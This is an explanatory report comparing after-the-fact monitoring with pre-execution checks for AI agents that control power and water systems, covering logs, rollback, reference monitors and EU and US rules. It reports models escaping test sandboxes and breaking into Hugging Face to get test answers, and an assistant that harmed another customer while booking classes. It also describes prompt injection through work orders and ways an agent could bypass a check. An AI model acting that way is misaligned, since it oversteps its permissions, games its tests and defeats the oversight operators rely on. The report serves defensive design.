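# Monitoring after the fact versus prevention: harmful actions by AI agents in critical infrastructure

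## How AI agents reach infrastructure controls and when a safeguard can act

Critical infrastructure usually means the power, water, transport and communications systems that a society cannot do without for long. Computers have controlled much of it for decades, following rules that engineers wrote and tested in advance. Operators are now starting to use AI agents as well. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, without a person directing each step. Some of those tools can change how a physical system runs, so an agent that uses one badly could flood a pumping station or black out a district.

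An operator can record what an AI agent does, review the record and repair whatever went wrong, or it can prevent harmful actions from taking effect. Most operators will do some of both, and the debate is over how far they can rely on monitoring and repair. That depends largely on how agents reach the equipment and how quickly a bad command causes damage.

### From a model's output to an open breaker

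Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a model trained on huge amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other government cyber security agencies co-wrote, distinguishes generative AI, whose output a person reads and uses, from agentic AI, which connects a model to other software so that it can plan and act without human intervention. The model connects to this software through tool calls. A tool call is a piece of the model's output, in an agreed format, that names a function and gives its parameters. An ordinary program reads the output, finds the tool call and runs the function. Only this program acts on the equipment directly, using whatever credentials the operator has given it.

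*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes this chain for an electricity grid. For example, suppose a control-room engineer asks an agent to clear a fault code on a transmission line. The program around the model sends it the request, the present state of the network, the open alarms and the work order as text. The model replies with a tool call equivalent to "open branch 7", where a branch is a line or transformer that joins two points of the network. A tool broker, the program that handles tool calls, confirms that opening a branch is a recognized command and that branch 7 exists. It passes the command to the control software, which sends it to a controller in the substation. The controller trips the circuit breaker, which stops the current. Sensors report the new state, and the agent uses the report to choose its next step.

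The result can be dangerous even if every link in that chain works as designed. Rafy points out that if branch 7 was heavily loaded, opening it may cut off part of the network or push the flow onto another line beyond that line's rating. A format check will still pass the command because it is well formed, but whether the command is safe depends on the state of the grid at that moment, which the check does not examine.

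Conventional controllers already act without human approval, but an engineer can read their rules and test them one by one. An AI agent works out its actions as it goes from the text it is given, and developers usually build some randomness into an LLM's output, so the agent may issue different commands in the same situation. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave later than it would be for a controller with fixed rules.

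### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of offices and data centres. NIST, the US standards institute, includes industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems among its examples in its 2023 guide to OT security. The two kinds of OT most relevant here are programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems. A PLC is a rugged computer, installed beside the equipment, that reads sensors and sets outputs such as a pump's speed in a short, repeating cycle. A SCADA system brings readings from many PLCs into a control room and sends commands back to them. Operators monitor and control it through screens called human-machine interfaces.

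The Purdue Model arranges industrial systems in levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the business network at the top. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that gives examples of AI at each level. The examples include both established and potential uses, so the table below shows where AI can fit but not how widely it is installed.

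| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI in the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Finding early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
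| 3, site-wide supervision | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, giving operators recommendations |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Corporate IT | Improving workflows, analysing exported OT data, detecting threats; AI agents and LLMs appear here |

The agencies found that predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a classification, typically work at levels 0 to 3. LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data copied out of the OT network. The agencies advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions in OT.

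An agent's level on the network diagram is little guide to what it has permission to do. The agencies' examples for the business levels include autonomous defence of both IT and OT systems, and a defence agent that can isolate a suspicious controller can affect the plant wherever its server is. Agents can also reach equipment less obviously, through people. An agent that writes maintenance orders does so through the crew that carries them out, and one that only recommends a switching operation does so through an operator who has got used to clicking "accept". Safety depends on whichever path from the agent's tools to a physical device has the fewest independent checks.

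### What utilities use today

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission issued an order on the use of AI by electric, gas and water utilities, as Walton (2026) reported in Utility Dive under the headline *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The order opened an inquiry rather than reporting the results of an audit, according to the full story in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. It gave utilities 60 days, until mid-November, to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission would then judge against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Reports are to follow twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The September coverage therefore includes the regulators' worries and some examples of current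 use, but no findings about how safely the utilities use AI.

The commission listed fabricated output, bias, opacity, privacy problems, misconfiguration, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness" as risks to the safety and reliability of the state's infrastructure. Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service described AI in critical infrastructure as a kind of threat that had not existed a few years earlier. National Grid, one of the larger utilities, replied that it was reviewing the inquiry and would supply the inventory.

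These examples of AI use are less risky than the uses people worry about, because the AI produces a forecast, a finding or an answer to a customer, and something or someone else operates the network. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to help free up connection capacity for large customers. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyze drone data so it can manage trees and undergrowth near its lines. Utilities in the state also use AI to predict outages and electricity use.

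It is unclear whether the inventories will reveal agents with more authority than that. The commission defined an AI system as one that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which covers both a drone-image classifier and a switching agent. Utilities must also state whether a model is classical machine learning or generative AI. Neither the definition nor that label separates software that informs a dispatcher from software that can send a command, so readers of the filings will have to find that distinction in the utilities' descriptions of each use.

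Reporting from outside New York gives a similar picture. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven output and poor auditability were holding back wider use. Utility Dive's editors also list the pooling of small generators and batteries, and demand response, in which a utility gets customers to cut their consumption when supply is tight. Demand response changes how physical equipment behaves, but the editors attribute it to deep-learning algorithms, not agents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a 2024 workshop report that infrastructure operators had used predictive AI for many years and had only recently begun to use agents. The workshop also stressed that operators have very unequal money and staff, so a small water company's practice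 may differ from Consolidated Edison's.

Official statements suggest faster movement. When CISA (2026) announced the six-agency guidance on agents in May, it described agentic systems as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments", a phrase that covers far more than utilities. The US Department of Energy is funding development nearer to the controls. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the department's Genesis Mission as supporting AI tools that manage grid operations and assist operators in real time. This funding shows the department's goals for the technology, but not that any control room has adopted it.

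Rafy lists five LLM systems for power operations and classes four of them as executing actions: GAIA for dispatch, PowerAgent for workflows, Grid-Agent for repairing violations of operating limits, and GridMind for analysis. The fifth, ChatGrid, answers questions and draws pictures of the network. Rafy found no report that any of the four uses a fixed, rule-based check on the physical consequences of each action before releasing it. Grid-Agent came closest, with a trial environment simulated by a language model. All five are research systems, and the list doesn't show that a utility has connected any of them to live equipment. Rafy's own design ran on a simulated 14-node test network, with a random generator in place of the agent.

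None of these accounts describes a utility that lets an LLM agent operate breakers or pumps on its own. This does not show that no utility does so, because New York's utilities did not have to file an inventory until September 2026, and The News International described the state's requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country.

### Error, manipulation and intrusion

A harmful command can reach a breaker when the operator's own agent makes an error, when that agent is manipulated, or when an outside agent breaks in. The operator controls different things in each case.

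An agent can make a harmful error without any attacker involved, by misreading the situation or completing its task in a way nobody wanted. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user, and could not reverse the change. This was ordinary IT with small stakes, but the same thing can happen wherever an agent has permission to take an action that serves its task but that the user has not approved.

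An attacker can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means writing instructions into material that the model will process. The model then follows them as if they came from its operator. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In a control room, Rafy suggests, the instructions could be in an equipment description, a vendor's document, a maintenance ticket or a note on an alarm. The fault-code job above becomes an attack if someone has added an instruction to the work order to open a heavily loaded line. The weakness is hard to remove because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and researchers have no reliable way to keep the two apart inside it. Network barriers are not enough either, because the attacker can use the agent's existing access to the breaker.

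In an intrusion, someone else's agent breaks into the operator's network. CSET distinguishes this malicious use of AI against infrastructure from vulnerabilities and failures in AI that operators have deployed. The distinction is useful because an operator chooses its own agent's tools, holds its logs and can switch it off. It has no such control over an intruder's agent, so it must rely on defences that apply to any intruder, human or not. The discussion below is mainly about error and manipulation, because in both cases the operator can choose between prevention and repair.

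### Safeguards on one timeline

The safeguards that people propose for agents differ in many ways, but they are easiest to compare by when they act. In the order in which a single command would meet them:

1. Design and permissions come before any command exists. The operator decides which tools the agent has, which devices they reach and within what range. In Rafy's design the agent holds no credentials for the equipment at all. This is a preventive control, meaning anything that stops a harmful action from taking effect or makes it impossible for the agent to take.

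2. A pre-execution check is a preventive control that examines each proposed action and releases or refuses it. It stands between the tool call and the control software. It might test the command against invariants, conditions that must always hold, such as "no line carries more than its rating". A person who must approve each command occupies the same position. The price of any such check is the false block, a safe action that it refuses.

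3. Live monitoring means watching the agent while it works, with the power to interrupt it. In its July advice the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended alerts for anomalous behaviour and a means of halting the agent, along with logs of actions and outcomes.

4. Post-hoc monitoring means recording and reviewing what the agent did after the action has taken effect, whether minutes later or at the end of the quarter.

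5. Recovery includes repair, compensation and rollback, which is the return of a system to a known good earlier state.

The pre-execution check acts before a command takes effect, and everything below it on the list acts afterward. Live monitoring can still prevent harm by blocking commands the agent has not yet sent. If an agent needs five steps to do damage and the monitor halts it after two, the damage is prevented. If one step is enough, halting the agent does not reverse that step, because a pump keeps running when the software that started it stops. Someone has to send the opposite command, or the plant's own protection systems have to act.

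Many plants have a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a set limit, regardless of commands from the main controls. Like monitoring, the system acts after a command has taken effect, but it doesn't rely on a person to notice the problem, and its designers can fix its reaction time in advance. It responds only when the process crosses a limit that the designers included.

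### The time condition

Call the time between an action taking effect and damage that cannot be undone the time to harm. A response that begins after the action can prevent that damage only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm*

Monitoring helps only if the response comes before the harm occurs or the harm can be undone. Most of the dispute between monitoring and prevention is about how often either condition holds in real infrastructure, and for which actions.

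An example with invented figures illustrates the inequality. An agent speeds up a pump so that 200 cubic metres more water per hour enters a tank than leaves it. The tank has 600 cubic metres to spare, so after three hours it overflows into the electrical room next door. If staff need half an hour to agree on what is wrong and shut the pump down, they must notice the problem within two and a half hours. A working level alarm in a staffed control room would easily alert them in time. A reviewer who reads the agent's log once a day would have only about a 10 percent chance (2.5 in 24) of catching it in time, assuming the action happens at a random time and the reviewer spots the error immediately.

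Opening the breaker can leave much less time to respond. If branch 7 was the only supply to a district, the district loses power as soon as the breaker opens, and no monitor is fast enough to prevent it. If other lines can take over, the flow shifts to them at once. An overloaded line takes time to heat, so an operator may have minutes to act, unless protective relays disconnect that line first and shift its load to the next. Time to harm depends on both the action and the state of the network, so an operator cannot look it up in a list of commands. A monitoring plan that leaves enough time on a mild afternoon may not do so at the evening peak, and a preventive check that ignores the current load will let through commands it should block.

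The terms on the left of the inequality also vary. Detection time has no upper limit if no sensor or log records the change, or if the operator's screen shows wrong readings. Decision time grows when the agent has sent many commands and nobody knows which of them caused the damage. Stopping time includes the drive to the site if the remote connection has failed.

Rollback can restore a setpoint or a configuration file exactly, but it can't undo every physical effect of an action. Closing a breaker restores power without undoing the harm from the hours a hospital or smelter spent without it, and restoring a saved configuration doesn't repair a burnt-out transformer. An operator who relies on undoing harm has to work out, for each action, what can be returned to its earlier state and what can only be replaced or paid for.

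## The case for monitoring and recovery

Some security specialists assume that AI agents will do damage whatever an operator does to prevent it. They argue that the operator should put most of its effort into detecting failures early, containing them and recovering from them, an approach they call resilience. Vaibhav Sahgal, who led the survey behind Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), said that "disruption must now be assumed" and that leaders should ask how well prepared they are to contain it. An operator with this view can keep its preventive controls, but would expect its next million dollars to do more good in monitoring and recovery than in further checks.

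### Why prevention may not be enough

A pre-execution check can block only what its designers thought to describe. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reviews several incidents from July and August 2026 in which AI models escaped the closed environments where developers were testing them. OpenAI had isolated its models, but they exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test. The models were pursuing the task they had been given, but in a way the testers had not foreseen.

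That evidence comes from ordinary IT and from models working on a hacking exercise. A control network accepts far fewer kinds of command than the internet does, so its engineers can list more of what might go wrong. They still can't list everything, because the harm a command does depends on the state of the plant when the command arrives, as with the loaded line in the earlier example.

An agent's permissions also change over time. An article from INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, describes how organizations widen agents' permissions a little at a time, often without reviewing what the permissions allow in combination. A tool connected for one job becomes available for all the agent's other jobs. The list of permissions approved at the last review is then out of date, and the operator needs a log to find out what the agent does now.

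Engineers have learnt many of their safety rules from accidents. In August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the grid, which now cover trees near major lines. Rules for AI agents may well emerge the same way, from a failure and an investigation that depends on good records. An operator who expects this will want the early failures to be small, such as a wrong work order at one site.

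The 2003 blackout also shows that failing to act can do as much harm as acting. The US-Canadian task force that investigated it concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have averted the wider collapse. Disconnecting thousands of customers is the kind of command a cautious check would refuse. A check can also crash, and if the operator has set it to refuse everything while it is down, an agent can't start a standby pump. Refusing an action in an office usually leaves things as they were, but a pumping station keeps filling with water. The weight of this objection depends on how often a check blocks safe actions.

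Many of an agent's actions are easy to reverse, and checking each of these in advance may take more work than fixing the mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent makes 1,000 small setpoint changes a day, that two of them are wrong, and that an engineer needs 20 minutes to find and reverse each error. Fixing the errors would take 40 minutes a day, while having a person approve every change, at 30 seconds each, would take more than eight hours. An automatic check would require much less work than human approval, though someone has to build it and keep its rules current. The comparison also assumes that the two wrong changes do no lasting damage before the engineer reverses them.

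An operator that prevents nearly all harmful actions still needs records of the ones it fails to prevent. If an AI agent controlling a pump floods a basement, someone has to find out whether the agent misread a sensor, followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a maintenance ticket, or did what an engineer told it to do. Both the repair and who pays for the damage depend on the cause.

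### Identities and logs

Suppose three agents and the night shift all send commands through one account. After a flood, the log shows only that this account sped up pump 4. A good system gives each agent its own identity, meaning a name and a credential that no other agent or person uses. The operator links that identity to a record of who approved the agent, which model version it runs and which devices it may command. Investigators can then see which agent acted, and the operator can cancel one agent's credential without interrupting the other agents or the staff.

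The agent must not be able to write to its own log, or an attacker who controls the agent will also control the evidence. The tool broker is a better place to create the log because every command already goes through it. For each command, it can record the time, the agent's identity, the text the model had received, the exact tool call and the controller's reply. It should immediately send each record to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the broker change old ones. Sensor readings that arrive by another route let an investigator compare what the agent ordered with what the equipment did.

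Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also calls for auditable logs of an agent's reasoning in its standard for government bodies that use AI agents. These logs can help a reviewer, but the model generates the reasoning text, which may not match what produced the action.

### How chained hashes expose tampering

Someone with administrator rights on the log machine could still edit a record. Chained hashes make the edit visible. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length; SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same code, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a code. In a chained log, the program computes each record's hash from the record's contents together with the hash of the record before it:

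*hash of record n = H(contents of record n, hash of record n − 1)*

Here are three records from the pump example, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Record | Contents | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, agent P3 sets pump 4 to 60% | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:05, agent P3 sets pump 4 to 95% | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | 14:20, high-level alarm in tank 2 | b90a | 41d7 |

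Suppose someone changes the figure in record 2 to 65% to hide the jump to 95%. An auditor who recomputes that record's hash gets, say, 2f68, which doesn't match the stored b90a. The forger can replace b90a with 2f68, but record 3 still holds b90a as the hash of the record before it. Correcting that entry changes the hash of record 3, perhaps to e053, and in a longer log the forger would have to correct every later record too. Deleting record 2 would also show, because record 3 would then follow a record whose hash is 7c1e, not b90a.

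A forger who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash and leave an unbroken chain. The operator therefore has to send copies of the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach, such as a regulator's server or a write-once disk. If the copy from 14:21 is 41d7 and record 3 now has the hash e053, the auditor knows someone has altered the log. The outside copy also exposes a forger who deletes records from the end, since doing so doesn't break the rest of the chain. Copies need to be frequent because a forger can rewrite anything the broker has logged since the last one undetected.

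The chain doesn't recover the original text, so the operator needs a second copy of the log. It also doesn't show that a record was true when the broker wrote it, because a false sensor reading gets a valid hash like any other entry.

### Interruption, rollback and manual operation

In its standard for government services, the Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches, rollback to the last known safe state, and people who watch the agents and step in when necessary. It also asks for approvals at set decision points, so the standard combines prevention with monitoring and recovery. Physical plant needs the same tools, but each is harder to use there.

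Interruption has to be quick because agents build on their own mistakes. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. The INFORMS article describes a case in which an error fed into a second agent's decision before any person knew about it. The stop control should therefore work at the broker, which can cancel the agent's credential and drop any waiting commands, rather than by sending the agent a message asking it to stop. The operator can also let alarms trigger the stop automatically, for instance when an agent sends far more commands than usual or a tank's level keeps rising after the agent has reported it steady.

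The operator must decide beforehand what the equipment will do once the agent has stopped. If a pump holds its last speed and that speed was the mistake, it will keep flooding the basement, so it may be better to return control to a conventional controller. A switching job that stops halfway could leave a district supplied by a single line, so engineers have to mark the points at which such jobs can safely stop.

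To allow rollback, the broker saves the current settings before each change, in a place the agent can't reach. If the agent has made several changes that depend on one another, the operator normally undoes them in reverse order. Each reversal is itself a command to live equipment. Closing a breaker that the agent opened an hour ago could energize a line where a repair crew has since started work, so somebody has to compare the plant's current state with the saved one before restoring anything.

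To test a rollback, an operator restores the saved settings on a spare controller or a simulated plant, confirms that it behaves as before, and times the process. If the process takes 50 minutes, that counts towards the time to stop in the time condition. Without ever having run this test, the operator doesn't know whether the condition holds.

Staff also need to be able to run the plant with no agent and no remote connection. In December 2015 human intruders opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. A utility that has let its field crews go, or whose crews have never practised this, couldn't count on doing the same. In May 2026 CISA urged infrastructure providers to plan for staying in operation through a cyber attack.

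### The Economist and Rubrik survey

Few large companies say they are ready for this. Economist Enterprise, a commercial arm of The Economist Group, surveyed 804 executives at or above vice-president level between December 2025 and January 2026. They worked in nine countries, at organizations that had AI agents in operation and yearly revenue of at least $500 million. About 98% said their organization had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Two-thirds lacked full visibility into their agents, and only 30% had robust, fully tested rollback.

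Other answers suggest that many organizations have recovery plans they aren't ready to carry out. Although 95% had targets for recovery time, nearly half of those targets were informal or loosely defined, and 43% of respondents said their recovery processes left out some agents or types of incident. The organizations put 55% of their cybersecurity budgets into prevention and 45% into response and recovery, and their leaders expected prevention to keep the larger share until 2030. Economist Enterprise treats this as an imbalance that companies should correct.

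Rubrik, which supported the study, sells backup and recovery products, including one for undoing agents' mistakes, so it gains if readers conclude that companies underspend on recovery. In the announcement, Rubrik executive Kavitha Mariappan says that two-thirds of organizations can't tell you what their agents did five minutes ago. That goes further than the figures, because a company that lacks full visibility may be missing only one agent out of fifty. The 98% figure is also hard to interpret, because the announcement doesn't specify how bad an incident had to be to count as disruptive.

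The budget split doesn't show which side is too small, because it doesn't measure the losses that each kind of spending avoided. The rollback result is more useful. It supports the conclusion that companies have a gap that more spending could close, but also that most of them can't rely on recovery until they close it. The announcement gives no separate results for utilities, and the respondents were describing company systems in general, so the survey is weak evidence about control rooms, where rollback is probably harder.

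### Legal duties in the European Union

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Its critical-infrastructure category, point 2 of Annex III, covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out.

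In July 2026, the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in an amending law that the Future of Life Institute publishes as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The preamble to the same law, published in the Official Journal as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves it to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to determine the intended purpose. Even if a vendor sells a pump-scheduling agent as an energy saver, the agent seems to qualify if a malfunction could flood an occupied building. It is less clear whether an agent that could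 only damage equipment qualifies, since the definition mentions property and the exception does not.

None of the high-risk duties applies to infrastructure operators yet. The amending law moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market or in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private water company that installs an agent in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might never have to meet these duties.

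From December 2027, Article 12 of the Act (Future of Life Institute edition) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so an infrastructure operator has to decide whether to log, for example, the state of the network at the time of each command.

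Article 26 of the Act sets out the duties of the operator, which it calls the deployer. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which may be too short if a badly set controller takes a year to wear out a bearing. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee and interrupt it.

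Article 73 in the European Commission's text of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. A provider has at most two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and 15 days for most other serious incidents, counted from when the provider or the operator becomes aware of the incident. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. The law that postponed the high-risk duties did not postpone Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the reporting duty seems to apply to no infrastructure systems before December 2027.

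Even then, few utilities may end up reporting under Article 73. A provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law must report only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the Commission's draft guidance applies this exemption to critical infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's main cyber security law. A utility that builds its own agent could use the exemption as the agent's provider, but an outside vendor that NIS2 doesn't cover might still face the two-day limit.

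### The pending US rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many US operators to report cyber incidents to CISA, but the rule that puts it into effect is not final. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10. CISA had proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finalize it. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

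Once the rule takes effect, an operator will have 72 hours to report an incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The proposed version would affect an estimated 316,244 organizations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. That number may change. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the final text was not public and that industry was still contesting which organizations and incidents it should cover.

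It is also unclear whether the rule will cover an agent's mistake when no attacker is involved. According to Mascellino, respondents to CISA's new voluntary form indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. None of these categories fits well when an agent misreads a work order and opens the wrong breaker.

The table sorts the European and American duties by when they can affect the harm.

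| Duty | Applies from | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU: provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements | December 2, 2027 | Before the system goes into use |
| EU: trained people oversee the system | December 2, 2027 | Before harm if they can stop a command or interrupt in time, otherwise after |
| EU: system logs events automatically | December 2, 2027 | Recording starts before any harm, but review usually follows it |
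| EU: operator monitors, and suspends use if it suspects a risk | December 2, 2027 | After a warning sign, before further harm |
| EU: operator keeps logs for at least six months | December 2, 2027 | After |
| EU: provider reports and investigates serious incidents | In practice, December 2, 2027 | After, though corrections can prevent a repeat |
| US: operator reports incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | Pending | After, though warnings can protect others |

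None of these duties requires operators to check each command before it takes effect. Operators who must comply already need logs, trained overseers and a reporting procedure, so a good monitoring system costs them less to add. But an operator can meet a 72-hour reporting deadline without having detected a three-second failure in time to stop it.

### What recovery cannot restore

Rollback restores data and settings, but it cannot repair a burnt-out transformer, and a replacement can take more than a year to arrive. If an agent sets the chemical dose at a water works too high, an operator can restore the old setting in a second, but the contaminated water is already in the mains. The company has to warn its customers and flush the pipes, and some people may already have drunk the water.

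The Commission's draft guidance makes a similar distinction. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), it treats a disruption as irreversible if, for instance, physical infrastructure needs rebuilding, essential data cannot be restored, or the incident has destroyed specialised equipment that cannot be replaced quickly. The Ukrainian crews could restore power by hand in 2015 because the intruders had left the breakers and transformers in working order.

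## The case for checking each action before it takes effect

Supporters of pre-execution checks point first to commands that leave no time for a response, such as opening the breaker on a district's only supply line. They would let the agent propose an action and have separate software with fixed rules decide whether to allow it. This software is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same command and plant state.

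Since the nineteenth century, railways have checked signallers' actions before they take effect. A signaller sets a route by pulling levers, and a mechanism called an interlocking connects the levers so that a signal can't allow a train to proceed while the track ahead is open to a conflicting train. Network Rail's *Interlocking* (2016) says the mechanism "prevents the accidental setting up of conflicting routes". The interlocking works equally well whether the signaller is tired, misinformed or malicious, because it responds only to the positions of the levers.

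Control engineers later applied the same idea to software they couldn't fully verify. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs a machine only while a trusted module can keep the machine safe or hand it over to a simpler, verified controller. A later version works even when the engineers can't inspect how the advanced controller works, as is the case for a utility that rents an AI model from a vendor.

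Vendors also replace their models every few months. If a utility based its safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to run) on one model's good behaviour, it would have to redo the argument for the next model. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that "the safety case should attach to the gate, not to the generator", meaning to a separate check rather than to the model. The utility could then change the model and keep the argument. The paper warns that this holds only under certain conditions, which one common way of certifying such systems violates.

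A check can stop harmful commands that its designers did not foresee if they describe the states of the plant they want to avoid, such as an overloaded line, and have software predict whether each command would lead to one. This partly answers critics who object that a check can block only what its designers thought to describe, which is a serious problem for a list of forbidden commands. Grid engineers can draw on a century of accidents to identify the kinds of damage to guard against, though the check would still miss any kind they left out.

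Such a check can also be fast. The one in Rafy's TwinGridShield usually took less than half a millisecond on a small test grid. At that speed, checking the 1,000 daily setpoint changes in the earlier example would take less than a second in total.

### The reference monitor

Computer scientists' standard requirements for such a check date from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write and run any program they liked, so the designers had to assume that a program might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. Anderson's three requirements for the monitor each have a direct equivalent for an AI agent.

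The monitor must always run. Anderson reasoned that if some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security system and have to meet the same standards. A grid agent must therefore have no way to reach a breaker except through the check, which is why the agent in Rafy's design has no credentials for the equipment. It is easy to leave another path open by accident. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kairos* that a check on an agent's declared tools misses whatever the agent does through a script it writes and runs itself. Their system puts the whole agent in a virtual machine and checks everything that leaves the machine, whether it came from a tool or a script.

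The monitor must also be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the monitor can give itself any permission. The protection has to cover the monitor's data as well as its code, because an agent that can edit the file of line ratings can get a dangerous command approved without changing the code.

Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson criticised GCOS III, an operating system of the time, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for this. A large language model fails this requirement by a much wider margin, because it has billions of parameters that nobody can read as rules. A program that compares predicted flows with line ratings can be short enough to meet it.

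Testing the untrusted program is no substitute for a monitor. Anderson noted that teams of friendly attackers had so far broken into every system they were known to have tried, and that fixing the flaws they found gave no assurance that none remained. Even if a team had failed to break in, the system's security would have been unknown. Similarly, an operator that tries a thousand planted instructions on an agent and sees no harmful command still doesn't know that the agent is safe, because the next attacker may write an instruction that produces one.

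Recent research applies the reference monitor to agents directly. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), places one at the point where an agent calls its tools. Its rules can depend on an action's history, including which message started it and which approvals came before it. A utility could use such a rule to refuse any switching command that didn't trace back to an approved work order. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves mathematically that a monitor's rules hold whatever actions the agent proposes, provided that every effect passes through the monitor and the monitor interprets each one correctly.

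Researchers can also use proofs to find mistakes in the rules themselves. *Tether* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test whether a set of rules could ever let an agent reach a named bad state. A language model writes the proof, but Lean accepts it only if every step is valid, so nobody has to trust the model. This still takes considerable work. The *Tether* experiments, which were about protecting ordinary software and its secrets, used 24 rules and many exemptions.

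### Schneider's theorem

Even a perfect reference monitor can't enforce every rule an operator might want. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program step by step and halting it when its next step would break a rule.

"Safety property" has a technical meaning here. It is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where every violation occurs at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it. If σ is a run of the program and σ[..i] is its first i steps, a rule is a safety property when

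*for every run σ that breaks the rule, there is an i such that every run starting with σ[..i] also breaks it*

The rule that no power line may carry more than its rating is a safety property. Once a line exceeds its rating, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

The theorem follows from the limits of this kind of monitor. It observes one run at a time, so it can't apply a rule that compares different runs. It also can't allow a violation that a later step might correct, because it can't observe future steps and the program may stop before the correction. Since it has to halt the program at a particular step, each violation must be recognisable after a finite number of steps. Any rule that fits these limits is a safety property.

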